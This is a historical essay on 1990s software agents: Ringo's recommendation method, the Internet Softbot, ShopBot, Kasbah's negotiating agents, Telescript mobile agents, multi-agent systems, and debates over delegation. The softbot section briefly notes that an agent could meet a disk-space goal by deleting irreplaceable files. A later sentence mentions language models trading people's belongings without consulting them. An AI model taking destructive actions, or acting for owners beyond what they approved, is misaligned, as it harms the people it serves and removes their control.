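Ringo recommended music by comparing people's tastes. *Social Information Filtering* (Shardanand and Maes, 1995) described the method as automating word of mouth. A new user received a list of 125 artists by email and rated the familiar ones from 1 ("pass the earplugs") to 7. Ringo found other users with similar ratings and used their opinions to predict how much the new user would like artists he or she had not rated. It needed no information about the music itself, which computers of the time could not analyse well enough to be useful.

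The method depends on how one measures similarity. The standard measure, the Pearson correlation, compares each rating with that person's own average. Suppose one user rates three artists 5, 6 and 7, and another rates the same artists 1, 2 and 3. Their ratings rise together, so the correlation is a perfect 1, even though one of them likes all three artists and the other dislikes them all. Shardanand and Maes therefore measured every rating from 4, the middle of the scale:

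r = Σ(x − 4)(y − 4) ÷ √(Σ(x − 4)² × Σ(y − 4)²)

x and y are the two users' ratings of the same artist, and the sums run over the artists both have rated. In the example this gives −10 ÷ 14, or about −0.71, so the two users no longer count as similar. To predict a rating, Ringo averaged the ratings of users whose similarity was above a chosen minimum, giving more weight to the most similar. If a user with similarity 0.9 rated a band 6 and another with similarity 0.6 rated it 4, the prediction would be (0.9 × 6 + 0.6 × 4) ÷ 1.5 = 5.2.

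To test this, Shardanand and Maes took the profiles of 1,000 users, removed a random 20% of the ratings and predicted them from the rest. For comparison, they also predicted each removed rating with the artist's average score. The table gives the average error in points on the seven-point scale. Extreme ratings are those of 2 or less or 6 or more, which matter most to someone looking for music to buy or avoid.

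| Method | Error, all ratings | Error, extreme ratings | Ratings it could predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artist's average | 1.3 | 1.8 | 90% |
| Standard correlation, minimum 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 95% |
| Ringo's correlation, minimum 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 91% |
| Average squared difference between users | 1.0 | 1.2 | 70% |
| Similarity between artists, minimum 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 65% |

Ringo's method cut the error on extreme ratings by a third compared with predicting the artist's average rating. Shardanand and Maes considered it the best overall because it combined a low error with a high share of ratings it could predict. Its advantage over the standard correlation is too small to matter much, though, and the large gain came from using similar people's opinions. Shardanand and Maes guessed, without measuring it, that people asked to rate the same artists again would differ from their earlier ratings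 by about one point. If so, no method could do much better.

Public use supported the test results. Ringo opened on 1 July 1994 with announcements in only four online discussion groups, and by September it had 2,100 users and was handling almost 500 messages a day. Users also added artists to the database, which grew from 575 to more than 3,000. In the first weeks they complained about bad recommendations, because the service had too few people to compare. Later, more and more wrote that it was "unnervingly accurate". These letters are weaker evidence than the withheld ratings because they came from people who chose to write. Still, people kept using the service, so they must have found it useful. Maes's company, Agents, Inc., later became Firefly, and Microsoft bought it in 1998.

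### The Internet Softbot

Maes's agents learned what a user usually did. Oren Etzioni and Daniel Weld of the University of Washington wanted a program that could carry out a request it had never seen before. Their 1994 paper, *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, described a program that works out the steps after the user says what should happen.

For example, a user could ask the softbot to send the budget memos to Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon (CMU). The user fills in a form, and the softbot translates it into logic: for every file that is a memo about the budget and does not contain the word "draft", make sure that Mitchell receives it. The softbot then has to identify Mitchell. It can't assume that the one Mitchell in its records is the only one at CMU, so it runs a network command that lists every Mitchell there. If there are several, it asks the user to choose. Before any search,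 it estimates how much work it would take, and if that is a lot, it asks the user for more information instead of searching the whole internet for Mitchells.

Next the softbot plans how to deliver the memos. Its programmers have described what must be true before each network command can run and what will be true afterwards. For instance, the directory service netfind can supply a person's email address only if the softbot provides the person's city or institution. If the softbot has neither, finding one becomes a new goal, and it may search for a technical report by that person, since reports usually name the author's institution. If a service is down, the softbot goes back and tries another route, whereas an ordinary script would stop unless its programmer had foreseen the problem.

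Etzioni and Weld wrote that planning methods of this kind can guarantee to find a plan if one exists, and that any plan they produce will achieve the goal, given stated assumptions. Such a plan can still be a bad one. In their example, a softbot asked to get a disk below 90% full could do so by deleting irreplaceable files. They proposed that a softbot should refuse to make destructive changes, tidy up after itself, use scarce resources sparingly and block human actions with unintended consequences. None of this had been implemented at the time.

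The softbot was a working program, but the evidence that it was useful consists of examples. Etzioni and Weld reported no user study and no figures for how often requests succeeded. They found that requests with some limits, such as "notify me when Etzioni logs in to some computer-science machine", worked best in practice because they didn't require endless questions or an enormous search. If a user mentioned "Mitchell", the program could not yet guess from context which Mitchell the user meant, as a human assistant might after seeing that morning's mail. Someone also had to write a logical description of every new service, which became a serious limitation once thousands of stores and other organisations were putting up their own websites.

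### Shopping programs

In 1995, Andersen Consulting built BargainFinder, which is usually counted as the first shopping agent. A user entered the name of a music CD, and BargainFinder compared its price at several online stores. Some stores blocked the program because they did not want to compete on price, and it eventually shut down.

Another obstacle was that web pages are laid out for people and each store has its own layout, so programmers normally had to write separate instructions for every store. Doorenbos, Etzioni and Weld (1997), at the University of Washington, presented ShopBot in *A Scalable Comparison-Shopping Agent for the World-Wide Web*. ShopBot could work out an unfamiliar store's layout from little more than the address of its home page.

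ShopBot first looks on the store's site for forms that might be product searches. It uses each one to search for a product that can't exist, such as "qrsabcddummynosuchprod", to learn what the store's "not found" page looks like. Then it searches for several popular products. Any page that doesn't resemble the "not found" page probably contains results. ShopBot removes the parts at the top and bottom that stay the same from page to page, and looks for a repeating layout pattern in what is left.

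This works because stores want to be easy for human customers to use. They usually provide a search form, describe all their products in the same format and start each description on a new line. ShopBot relies on all three, which leaves so few possible patterns that it can learn from a handful of pages. It repeats the procedure for each form and keeps the one that found the largest number of popular products. The learning is fairly slow, but ShopBot does it only once per store unless the site changes. When a customer asks for a product, ShopBot queries all the stores at the same time and lists the results by price.

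Doorenbos and colleagues tested ShopBot on computer software and music CDs. In a user study, they compared how well people found low prices for a set of software products with and without the program. ShopBot's users found better prices and spent much less time shopping. The researchers called these studies preliminary, but unlike Kozierok and Maes's simulation or the softbot's examples, the studies measured something a customer would care about.

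ShopBot needed an expert to describe each new type of product, including popular examples and hints for filling in search forms, and the researchers thought this was beyond an ordinary user. It also could not work with stores that had no search form. The researchers hoped later versions would help people decide what to buy, find reviews and watch for special offers, but ShopBot itself only compared prices.

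Etzioni and Weld co-founded Netbot to sell Jango, a program based on technology from this research. According to the University of Washington's *Software robot uses UW technology to ease on-line shopping* (1997), a test version was available by June 1997 and could list sellers, prices and reviews and start an order. Etzioni told the Puget Sound Business Journal that the program could directly query stores' databases, which the search engines of the day could not reach. He called it "a new beast on the Web", but the novelty he described was access to up-to-date prices, which has little to do with autonomy.

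That access depended on the stores' cooperation. ShopBot could relearn the layout of a store that rearranged its pages, but better learning does not help when a store refuses to answer. BargainFinder's trouble was therefore partly commercial. Stores with low prices gain customers by appearing in a comparison, but stores that charge more for better service have good reason to stay out, especially if the comparison shows only prices.

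### Kasbah

Kasbah went further by letting programs agree on the deal. Chavez and Maes wrote in *Kasbah* that they knew of no web service that tried to automate the buying and selling itself, and that their original idea was to reinvent classified advertisements. A user would create an agent to sell a camera, for example, and the agent would look for a buyer's agent and haggle with it.

Its largest early test took place on 30 October 1996 at a symposium at MIT's Media Lab. Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues report in *A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace* that about 200 people traded for six hours. Each participant received three objects, such as a mug or a box of chocolates, and 50 units of play money called bits. At the end of the day they could buy a bottle of wine for 70 bits, so anyone who wanted one had to sell something first. Participants created their agents at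 20 computer kiosks and carried pagers that told them when an agent had made a deal.

A seller chose a starting price, a lowest acceptable price and one of three strategies. An "anxious" agent lowered its price at a steady rate, a "cool-headed" one more slowly at first, and a "greedy" one hardly at all until near the end of the day. Suppose a seller starts at 60 bits and will accept 20. If the three curves follow the first, second and third power of the time elapsed, the prices halfway through would be:

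- anxious: 60 − 40 × 0.5 = 40 bits
- cool-headed: 60 − 40 × 0.5² = 50 bits
- greedy: 60 − 40 × 0.5³ = 55 bits

Buying agents worked the same way in reverse. Agents negotiated with only two kinds of message, a question about the other agent's current price and a binding offer to trade at a given price. On its turn, a selling agent found the buyer willing to pay the most, asked for that buyer's current price, and offered to sell at that price if it was above the seller's own. Agents always answered truthfully, so whichever agent had its turn first got the full benefit of any gap between their prices. If the seller's price was 40 and the buyer's was 45, they would trade at 45 on the seller's turn and at 40 on the buyer's.

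None of the agents changed its price in response to the market. A seller's agent would follow its curve down to 20 bits even if everyone else was getting 50, unless somebody bought the item first. The designers deliberately kept the agents simple. In early tests, people seemed uncomfortable handing a sale to a program whose behaviour was complex and hard to predict. Chavez and colleagues concluded that what users would accept might limit the intelligence of such agents more than AI technology did.

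The symposium gives that conclusion some support. Participants appeared to have little difficulty understanding their agents, and some created three agents with different strategies to sell the same object and see whether they behaved as promised. But the stakes were very low. Chavez and colleagues wrote that real money would not have fundamentally changed the experiment, yet they had chosen play money to avoid upsetting people if something went wrong. People who are happy to let a program sell a free mug may not let it sell their car. The Media Lab later planned a longer trial with up to 10,000 users, and *Kasbah@MIT* (Smith, 1998) described a version meant for real trade. In a more recent counterpart, Anthropic's *Project Deal*, language models traded employees' belongings without consulting the employees during the bargaining.

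### Were they agents, and did it matter?

The table compares the programs with the four properties of the weak notion of agency. The programs' designers might have disagreed with some of the verdicts.

| Program | Autonomy | Social ability | Reactivity | Pro-activeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maes's calendar agent | Yes, above the do-it threshold | Yes, it negotiates with other agents | Yes | Yes, it offers to take over tasks |
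| CAP | Little, a person confirms each suggestion | Only with its user | Yes | Limited to suggestions |
| Ringo | Little, it answers requests | Only with its users | Yes, but by email only once an hour | Hardly any |
| Internet Softbot | Yes, it chooses the steps | With its user and network services | Yes, it replans when a step fails | Yes, towards goals the user sets |
| ShopBot | Yes, when learning a store's layout | Only with its user | Limited | None while shopping |
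| Kasbah's agents | Yes, their deals are binding | Yes, with two kinds of message | They answer offers but ignore market prices | Yes, when the marketplace gives them a turn |

Maes's mail agent differed from her calendar agent mainly in social ability. At first it dealt only with its owner, but her group later let mail agents consult other users' agents when they had too little experience to make a suggestion. This also helped during the weeks before a new agent had learned enough to be useful.

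Kasbah shows how little pro-activeness can require. Its designers called an agent's search for a deal pro-active, but the marketplace program started each search by going through the agents in order and telling each one to "do its thing". A timer starts a payroll program in much the same way. Unlike the payroll program, a Kasbah agent then chose whom to approach and what to offer.

Ringo and ShopBot, the programs in this small group with the best evidence of usefulness, barely fit the weak notion. Ringo predicted withheld ratings for real users, and ShopBot saved shoppers time and money. Kasbah's agents and Maes's calendar agent come closest to having all four properties, but their published tests relied on play money and invented replies. This is partly because a recommendation or a price is easy to check, whereas testing delegation requires people who will trust a program with something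 they care about.

Calling these programs "agents" made no difference to most of the results. The calendar agent's predictions came from an existing technique called memory-based learning, and the softbot's plans came from established research on planning. The idea of an assistant did influence the designs, however. Maes and Kozierok took from it the idea that trust should grow gradually, which is why their program has two thresholds that the user can set. Kasbah, which could equally well have been called a bidding program, depended even more on delegation, since the experiment was about whether people would let a program make a binding deal for them.

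Ringo is the clearest case, because Maes presented the same kind of filter both as an agent and without that label. Her 1994 article on agents that reduce work and information overload, which Brandeis University's *Agents* summarises for students, included recommending entertainment among the tasks for an agent. A year later, she and Shardanand published their test results and called Ringo a system or a service. Their keywords included "personalized recommendation systems" but not agents. GroupLens, developed at the same time, used the standard correlation to recommend articles in online discussion groups. Its designers called it an "open architecture for collaborative filtering".

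## What did mobile agents and multi-agent systems achieve?

Maes's agents, Ringo and ShopBot each worked from one computer and fetched what they needed over the network. Mobile agents instead travelled to the data, which matched the public's picture of an agent as an errand-runner. By 1999 researchers and companies had built many systems for running mobile agents but had found few uses for them. Multi-agent systems, whose programs mostly stay where they are, had a better record, though it rests on a small number of industrial projects.

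### Telescript's travelling programs

General Magic's Telescript was the first commercial system for mobile agents. It treats a network as a collection of places, each offering a service to visiting agents (White, 1996, *Mobile Agent White Paper*). A ticket office and a florist might be two places on the same large computer, while the user's pocket device contains a home place. Most places have a resident agent that never moves, such as the one that sells tickets at the ticket office.

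To travel, an agent executes the instruction "go" and supplies a ticket that specifies the destination and other terms of the trip, such as a deadline. The system packs up the program with its current state and sends both. If the trip succeeds, the agent's next instruction runs at the destination. The agent can then use the instruction "meet" to contact another agent in the same place, though that agent may decline.

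Telescript gives computer owners some control over strangers' programs. Every agent carries a permit that limits what it can do, and the identity of the person or organisation it represents, which it can neither hide nor falsify. A permit can forbid certain kinds of action, such as creating other agents, and the system blocks any attempt at them. It can also set a maximum lifetime in seconds, size in bytes or amount of computation, and the system destroys an agent that exceeds any of these limits. The agent's owner, the place it visits and the operator of that part of the network can each issue a permit, and the agent gets only what all three allow. If its owner allows an hour and the place allows ten minutes, the agent has at most ten minutes.

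Permits could also work as a budget. *Info on Telescript*, a summary from 1994, gives the example of a place that charges an agent 30 "Teleclicks" for access to a resource. The budget was also meant to keep agents from crashing a computer by making too many copies of themselves. An agent had to share its allowance with any agents it created, so a thousand copies together couldn't spend more than the original could.

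White's programming example is a shopping agent that goes to a warehouse, checks a price and waits for it to fall to what its client will pay. The warehouse cuts all prices by 5% on the first of each month, which its customers don't know. Suppose an item costs $200 and the client will pay $180. The cuts bring the price to $190, then $180.50, then about $171.50, so the agent has to wait for the third. It spends at most 90% of its permitted lifetime on shopping and keeps the rest for the trip home. An agent that left on 15 January 1997 with a lifetime of 80 days would stop waiting after 72 days, on 28 March, four days before the third cut.

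Telescript went into service in AT&T's PersonaLink network. According to the journal Pen-Based Computing, the network's places included customers' electronic mailboxes. But White acknowledged in 1996 that the electronic marketplace he described did not exist yet. Danny Lange wrote in *Mobile Objects and Mobile Agents* (1998) that Telescript "had a short life" because its language and network design were proprietary. General Magic then implemented the same idea in Java, a programming language that ran on most computers.

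### Moving code, data and execution state

Moving a program before it starts is routine, and web browsers did it whenever they downloaded a Java applet, a small program that ran on the user's machine. A running program is harder to move because it has an execution state as well as code and data. The execution state records which instruction the program has reached and which procedures it is in the middle of.

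*Mobile Agent Systems*, a thesis chapter from the University of Southampton, distinguishes two ways of moving an agent between machines. Telescript and Dartmouth College's Agent Tcl moved the agent's code, data and execution state, so it resumed at its next instruction. TACOMA, from the universities of Tromsø and Cornell, moved only the code and the data the agent had saved. Its agents carried these in separate folders of a "briefcase" and restarted from the first line on each machine.

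An agent might visit ten shops to find the lowest price. If its full state moves, the programmer can put the travel instruction inside a loop, and the agent reaches the sixth shop on the sixth turn. If only its code and data move, the agent must save a note such as "five shops visited, lowest price $40" before it leaves, and read the note when it restarts. Moving the full state makes agents easier to write but the underlying system harder to build. Lange's own system, Aglets, used the restart method. Like other Java systems, it relied on the standard Java interpreter, which gave a program no way to copy out its execution state.

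### When is it worth sending a program?

White compared mobile agents with the remote procedure call, in which one computer requests a single operation from another and waits for the reply. Suppose a user wants to delete every file over two months old from a distant server. The user's computer requests a list of files, picks out the *n* old ones and requests each deletion separately. Every request has a reply, so this takes

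2(n + 1) messages

An agent needs only the message that carries it to the server, where it can choose and delete the files itself.

White counted messages, but users care more about time and cost. The table uses invented figures: 100 old files, 100 bytes for each ordinary message, and a 6,000-byte agent that sends back a 100-byte report. The slow link carries 1,200 bytes a second, roughly the speed of a mobile phone connection at the time, and each request and reply adds half a second of delay. The office network carries 1.25 million bytes a second and adds two thousandths of a second. The table leaves out computing time.

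| Method | Messages | Bytes sent | Slow link | Office network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate call for each file | 202 | 20,200 | 67 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| An agent that reports back | 2 | 6,100 | 6 seconds | Under 0.01 seconds |
| One call to a server that can delete files by age | 2 | 200 | 0.7 seconds | Under 0.01 seconds |

The first time comes from 20,200 ÷ 1,200 + 101 × 0.5 ≈ 67. On the slow link, the agent is faster than separate calls for eight or more files, but it sends fewer bytes only for 30 or more. On the office network, hardly anyone would notice the difference in time.

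The last row is the most awkward for White's case, because a server with the right procedure beats the agent on the slow link and at least matches it on the fast one. He answered that a customer can't persuade a large online service to add a procedure, but an agent lets each user add one. Sending a program therefore makes most sense for a job that the server's owner hasn't provided for, particularly over a slow link or with a lot of data.

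In *Mobile agent applications*, interviews published by Milojicic in 1999, Dag Johansen of the TACOMA project described terabytes of stored satellite images. His group sent agents of 5 to 6 kilobytes to filter the images where they were stored. The group built a conventional version for comparison and found that the agents saved a great deal of bandwidth. In another application, a mobile phone sent an agent to a weather server, where it waited for the conditions its owner had specified and then phoned the owner.

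Johansen's group had designed its first applications around agents that moved between several computers, but most agents in real applications made a single trip, which doesn't require most of Telescript's mechanisms. The satellite result is good evidence for running a program near the data, but much weaker evidence for programs that move from computer to computer.

### IBM's question and Lange's seven reasons

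In their 1995 report *Mobile Agents: Are They a Good Idea?*, Colin Harrison, David Chess and Aaron Kershenbaum of IBM examined each claimed advantage of mobile agents and looked for another way to achieve it. They found one in every case but a narrow exception, the real-time control of remote devices, where commands sent across a network may arrive too late. They also said that a computer would need a way to tell agents from viruses and a secure environment for visiting agents, which would restrict what the agents could do and slow them down.

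Harrison and his colleagues nevertheless favoured mobile agents. They found no single advantage overwhelming, but thought a widespread framework for agents would make a very large number of network services easier to provide.

Lange's 1998 paper gave seven reasons to use mobile agents. He had led the Aglets project at IBM before moving to General Magic. The table applies the IBM report's question to each reason.

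| Lange's reason | How mobility helps | Another way to get the same benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Less network traffic | The agent works next to the data | A database query, or a program sent once |
| No delay from distance | The agent controls a factory robot on the spot | A control program installed at the robot |
| New message formats | The agent brings the code that interprets them | Downloaded code, such as an applet |
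| Work while disconnected | The agent carries on after its owner's device goes offline | A request left with a server, as with email |
| Adapting to conditions | Agents spread themselves over the available computers | A scheduler that assigns the work |
| Running on different machines | The agent depends only on its execution environment | Any program in a portable language |
| Surviving failures | The agent moves away when a computer is about to shut down | Restarting from a saved copy |

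Two of these reasons are weaker than they look. Portability comes from the language and not from mobility, since a Java program that never moves is portable too. Moving to another computer helps only when the agent has warning of a shutdown, so it doesn't protect against sudden crashes.

Lange's best remaining argument is that mobile agents offer one technology in place of the many listed in the last column. He made this argument to Milojicic in 1999, while admitting that conventional methods could do almost everything mobile agents could. David Kotz, who co-directed the Agent Tcl project, agreed, and neither man thought mobile agents had a "killer application". By then the advocates had accepted IBM's main finding and were defending the general framework, which the IBM report had also favoured.

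It was hard to persuade people to install the framework. Agents need computers to run on, and Kotz saw little reason for owners to offer theirs. He ran a web server because he wanted people to see his content, but he had no reason to let strangers' agents use his machine to calculate digits of pi. When Dartmouth tried to start a worldwide network whose members would run each other's agents, only five people were willing to take part.

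Charles Petrie of Stanford, who worked on multi-agent systems, disputed the claim that mobile agents improved performance. He objected that General Magic had never shown that sending agents was more efficient than sending messages, and that it had wrongly assumed bandwidth would stay scarce. He said advocates had since moved on to recommending agents for slow links at the edge of the network, but those links were getting faster too. He also cited a 1999 paper in which Theilmann and Rothermel described a possible saving from mobile agents but admitted that hardly anyone had proved or measured such savings on the scale of the internet. Petrie was less fair to the IBM report, mentioning its exception for real-time control but not its support for a general framework.

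Security was the most common objection to mobile agents, and only half of it had a good answer. In a mailing-list message, *Re: Mobile agents: are they a good idea?*, Majewski (1995) pointed out that people already downloaded programs and ran them on trust. He argued that they would need languages that confine untrusted code anyway, and that these would remove the main objection to mobile agents. Such confinement protects the host computer, and Java soon offered it, though with flaws.

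It doesn't protect the agent, because the owner of a computer can in principle read or alter any program that runs on it. White's warehouse prevents the shopping agent from changing prices in the catalogue, but a dishonest warehouse owner could still read in the agent that its client will pay $180, and refuse to sell for less. *Info on Telescript* noted that a place could apparently hold agents to ransom only if someone tampered with the interpreter, but a dishonest owner can do that. In 1999 Johansen still considered protecting the agent the hardest security problem.

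On the evidence of the time, Harrison and his colleagues had the stronger argument about individual uses, but their hope for a general framework did no better than Lange's. Milojicic, who had worked on moving running programs between computers, wrote that "the promised deployment has not materialized". Asked whether he would develop Aglets again, Lange said he would do something else. He expected mobile agents to spread in disguise, and pointed to applets and software that updates itself over the network. Both are successes for mobile code, but in both the program moves before it runs, which Telescript's designers regarded as routine.

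Wooldridge and Jennings thought some of the wasted effort came from how developers defined an agent. In their experience, those who believed an agent had to be mobile proposed mobile agents even where stationary ones were the more obvious choice.

### How agents were to find and understand each other

Stationary agents have to communicate across the network, and at first they may not know which other agents exist. KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language), an agent communication language from the early 1990s, was meant to help with both problems. In this invented message, a traveller's program requests an air fare:

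```
(ask-one
  :sender      traveller-7
  :receiver    airline-2
  :language    KIF
  :ontology    air-fares
  :reply-with  q1
  :content     (fare Boston Chicago ?price))
```

The message type, "ask-one", requests a single answer, and "?price" marks the unknown. The content is in KIF, a language based on logic, and the ontology is an agreed set of definitions that defines "fare" for both programs. The airline's program would reply with a "tell" message containing the price and the label q1, so the traveller's program can match the answer to its question. Other programs can forward the message even if they can't interpret its content, because the type and address are separate from the content.

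If the traveller's program has no record of any airline's program, it can contact a facilitator, a program that keeps track of what other agents can do. The airline's program first sends the facilitator an "advertise" message describing the questions it can answer. The facilitator can then name the airline's program, pass on the question and bring back the answer, or pass on the question and have the airline's program reply directly to the traveller's. Genesereth and Ketchpel, who had made communication the test of agency, favoured facilitators because broadcasting every request to every program would use far too many resources on a large network.

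A second language, FIPA ACL, came from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a standards body founded in 1996. Its messages look much like KQML's, but each type has a formal definition in terms of beliefs and intentions. For example, agent *i* may inform agent *j* of φ only if

*i* believes φ, and *i* does not believe that *j* already has a view on φ

This gives "inform" a precise meaning, but nobody can check from the message alone whether the sender believes what it contains. The airline's program might store prices in a table with nothing that corresponds to a belief. A standard message format also does not guarantee a shared meaning. If one airline's fares include tax and another's don't, both can send correct messages and the traveller may still choose the wrong flight. People have to settle such points in the ontology and agree on it.

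In 1999 the US defence research agency DARPA was funding a much larger attempt to let agents find each other. Kotz told Milojicic that 20 to 25 groups were working on an "agent grid", where agents could register their services and look for others, so that the military could assemble a team of programs at very short notice. The project used Jini, an existing Java technology for connecting devices and services, as the basic register.

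### ARCHON and OASIS

Wooldridge and Jennings chose ARCHON, a European project that ran from 1989 to 1994, as their model of a multi-agent project. Jennings worked on it. Its best-known application helped operators at the Spanish electricity company Iberdrola deal with faults in the transmission network. When a fault occurs, the control room receives many alarms at once, but some may be misleading and others may fail to arrive. Iberdrola already had programs that could help with parts of the job, and ARCHON's designers wanted to make them work together without rewriting them.

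Each agent therefore combined a program that did the technical work with an added layer that decided when to run it and what to tell the other agents. The layer included a description of what the other agents could do and what information they needed, so agents could contact each other without a facilitator. One agent worked out which area had lost power while another used the alarms to look for the faulty equipment. The fault had to be within the area without power, so the first agent's result could shorten the second agent's list of possibly faulty equipment, for example from twelve items to three. Another agent planned how to restore power.

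The system had seven agents and went into use in an Iberdrola control room in 1994. Its developers reported that combining several kinds of evidence gave better diagnoses than the separate programs, and that the system could still produce a result if one of the diagnostic agents failed. Operators used it in their work, and few personal agents of the time had comparable practical use. However, it was a single installation, and most accounts of it come from the people who built it.

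OASIS, developed at the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute, advised air traffic controllers in Sydney on the order in which aircraft should land. Rao and Georgeff, who worked there, described one agent for each arriving aircraft and several agents with wider duties, such as modelling the wind and working out the landing sequence. For example, if the sequencing agent has given an aircraft a landing time of 10:20 but a headwind will delay it until 10:23, the aircraft's agent can look for a change of speed or route that makes up the time. If there isn't one, the sequence has to change.

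The designers built the agents around beliefs, desires and intentions. An aircraft's agent might believe that the wind has changed, have the goal of landing at 10:20, and be committed to a particular speed. It was hard to decide how often the agent should reconsider that commitment. An agent that never reconsiders will keep following a plan after it has become useless, but one that reconsiders after every small change in the wind may not decide in time.

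In tests at Sydney airport in 1995, OASIS ran more than 100 aircraft agents using live radar data while controllers directed traffic as usual. The trial therefore showed that a multi-agent system could keep up with a busy airport, but not whether aircraft would land sooner or more safely if controllers followed its advice.

Wooldridge and Jennings also cited a related system for diagnosing space shuttle faults in real time as proof that designs based on belief, desire and intention could handle very demanding work. The developers' test of that system was demanding, but they ran it on a simulator of the shuttle's thrusters, not in flight.

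None of these projects showed that agents were necessary. Wooldridge and Jennings wrote in 1998 that there was no evidence that any agent system could not have been built just as easily by other means. They made no exception for ARCHON, although Jennings had worked on it. The argument for using agents in these projects was that they suited the problem, since Iberdrola had several specialised programs and an airport has many aircraft whose situations change separately. Wooldridge and Jennings thought that even in such systems the part specific to agents was small. They compared it to the raisins in raisin bread, with conventional software as the bread.

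## Should people hand work to agents at all?

Most critics in the 1990s complained that agents did too little, or that ordinary software could do the same job. A few objected to delegation itself and thought people should be wary of it even if the program worked. They mainly had interface agents in mind. Their objection has several premises, and one can accept some without the others.

### Do people shrink to fit their agents?

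Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, made the most sweeping attack. His *Agents of Alienation* (1995) called the idea of intelligent agents "both wrong and evil". He argued that an agent differs from an ordinary filter only in the mind of its user. In his account, people who believe a program is smart defer to it, begin to think of it as a person, and then begin to think of themselves as being like the program. They end up keeping to the categories the program can represent. Lanier thought agents did more harm than other software because they contain a model of their owner, who unconsciously starts to behave in ways that fit it.

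Lanier's example was the Newton, Apple's handheld computer. He thought its owners contorted themselves to take simple notes and favoured tasks that fit into a database, such as "Call Mom!", which made the product look smart. In *My Problem with Agents*, a shorter piece for *Wired*, he compared this with credit ratings. People already arrange their lives to look good to crude databases, and he feared they would do the same with their taste in books, surgeons and blind dates.

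Lanier was annoyed by readers who thought he meant only that agents were not good enough yet. He did not think better agents would help, because an agent can seem smarter when its user has simply become less demanding. He saw the same flaw in the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. If the judge starts to fail, either the machine has improved or the judge has got worse. Any test that relies only on the user's opinion has this weakness. It matters less in tests such as the ShopBot study, which measured prices and time.

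The evidence that people defer to software is mixed. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) described studies at Microsoft in which human experts secretly played the part of a help system for Excel. Users often took its advice seriously even when it was wrong, although the researchers had told them the system was experimental. Thomas Erickson of Apple, in *Designing Agents as if People Mattered* (1997), reported the opposite reaction to DowQuest, a news database that accepted questions in plain English. Its first list of results usually included obviously irrelevant articles, and rather than lower their standards, some users decided it was no good and never tried it again. Both reports describe immediate reactions, whereas Lanier was worried about a gradual change in how people live.

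Maes answered a simpler version of Lanier's argument in two public debates with Ben Shneiderman, an interface researcher at the University of Maryland. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts. Maes accepted that someone who leaves car repairs to a mechanic never learns to fix cars, but said she would rather learn other things. This is a good answer to the worry that people will lose skills, but it doesn't address Lanier's worry that their wishes would become narrower, because a mechanic doesn't affect where you want to drive.

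Lanier himself suggested a better reply when he said he would be satisfied if users could edit an agent's profile of them. He said this would "murder" the agent by exposing how it worked, but that is true only if an agent has to be mysterious. A program can still run on its own after a user edits its rules, so it can still be autonomous in the sense of the weak notion. His argument therefore works against hidden profiles but not against agents in general. Malone and his colleagues also wanted users to be able to see and change an agent's rules. Erickson thought this was sensible but would not always work, because some programs, including DowQuest, ranked articles with a formula too complex for most users to benefit from an explanation. Lanier's worry is harder to answer for these programs.

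### Who decides what the user sees?

Lanier also expected outsiders to exploit agents. He wrote that if people see the world through an agent, advertisers will try to control it through bribery or hacking. Advertising agencies would become "counter-agent agencies" that learned enough about agents to attract them, and anyone without this knowledge would become invisible. He thought agents would also narrow what people saw. In his example, an agent infers that someone interested in Balinese ritual must like travel, and so would like a travel game show. If that person then sees mostly travel shows, the agent gets little evidence of its mistake.

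Lanier says that Maes and Nicholas Negroponte, the head of MIT's Media Lab, argued that agents would make society more equal by giving ordinary people the kind of staff only the rich could afford. He replied that truly disadvantaged people need food and shelter, not more network tools, and that an agent shopping for medicine or a child's education would expose its owner to a new kind of abuse. Giving everyone an assistant wouldn't resolve his worry, because an assistant who takes bribes serves both rich and poor badly.

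A stronger reply is that search engines pose the same danger. Lanier preferred to write his own queries for the search engine AltaVista, but whoever runs a search engine decides which pages come first, and advertisers have the same reason to influence that order. An agent does add a problem, because the user may never see the query. Someone who searches for cheap flights and gets a page of hotels will notice the mismatch, but it is harder to notice if a program chose the search. Lanier's premise is a good reason to ask who pays for a filter and to let users inspect its queries, but a weaker reason to do all the searching by hand.

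### Control and responsibility

Shneiderman, who had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982, used the debates to show how much users could do with it. His group's FilmFinder displayed 1,500 films as dots arranged by year and popularity. The user moved sliders to remove films that were too long or of the wrong type, and the display changed within a tenth of a second. Once fewer than 25 films were left, their titles appeared.

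Another display showed 4,700 young offenders by age and by how many days they had waited for a decision on their treatment. The rules allowed 25 days, and it was easy to see that many had waited longer. The display also had unexpected lines of dots, which the researchers first took for a bug. Clicking on the dots revealed a group of young people whom police in one county had brought in on the same day on the same drugs charge. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every pattern a person might notice at a glance.

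Shneiderman's main concern was responsibility. He argued that people feel in control when they can see what a system is doing and predict what it will do next, so they are willing to take responsibility for the result. CHI 97 (1997), the conference that hosted the second debate, added in its press release that most people want a sense of accomplishment. Shneiderman thought that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents encouraged people to blame the computer for failures that programmers or operators had caused. He also warned that in an emergency, the operators of an aircraft or a nuclear plant tend to switch off an automatic system they can't predict, even if it could have helped them.

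Delegation can make it unclear who is responsible for a mistake, as a trivial case involving Shneiderman's autofocus camera shows. Maes had suggested that the camera was a kind of agent. During the debate a colleague took photographs with it, and nearly all were out of focus because he did not know that it focused on whatever was in the centre of the picture. Shneiderman divided the blame between himself for not explaining this, the colleague, and perhaps the manufacturer for a design that gave no warning.

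Maes replied that direct control could not keep up with what people now used computers for. Twenty years earlier, she said, every file was where its user had put it, and nothing changed unless the user changed it. The Web changed constantly and had no overall structure to display, and many of its users had no training. She argued that people who have too much to do eventually have to delegate, and that designers "cannot just add more and more sliders and buttons". There were also tasks people did not want to do themselves. Even if her car had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, she would want someone else to repair it, and she would give up control of the details as long as the result was satisfactory.

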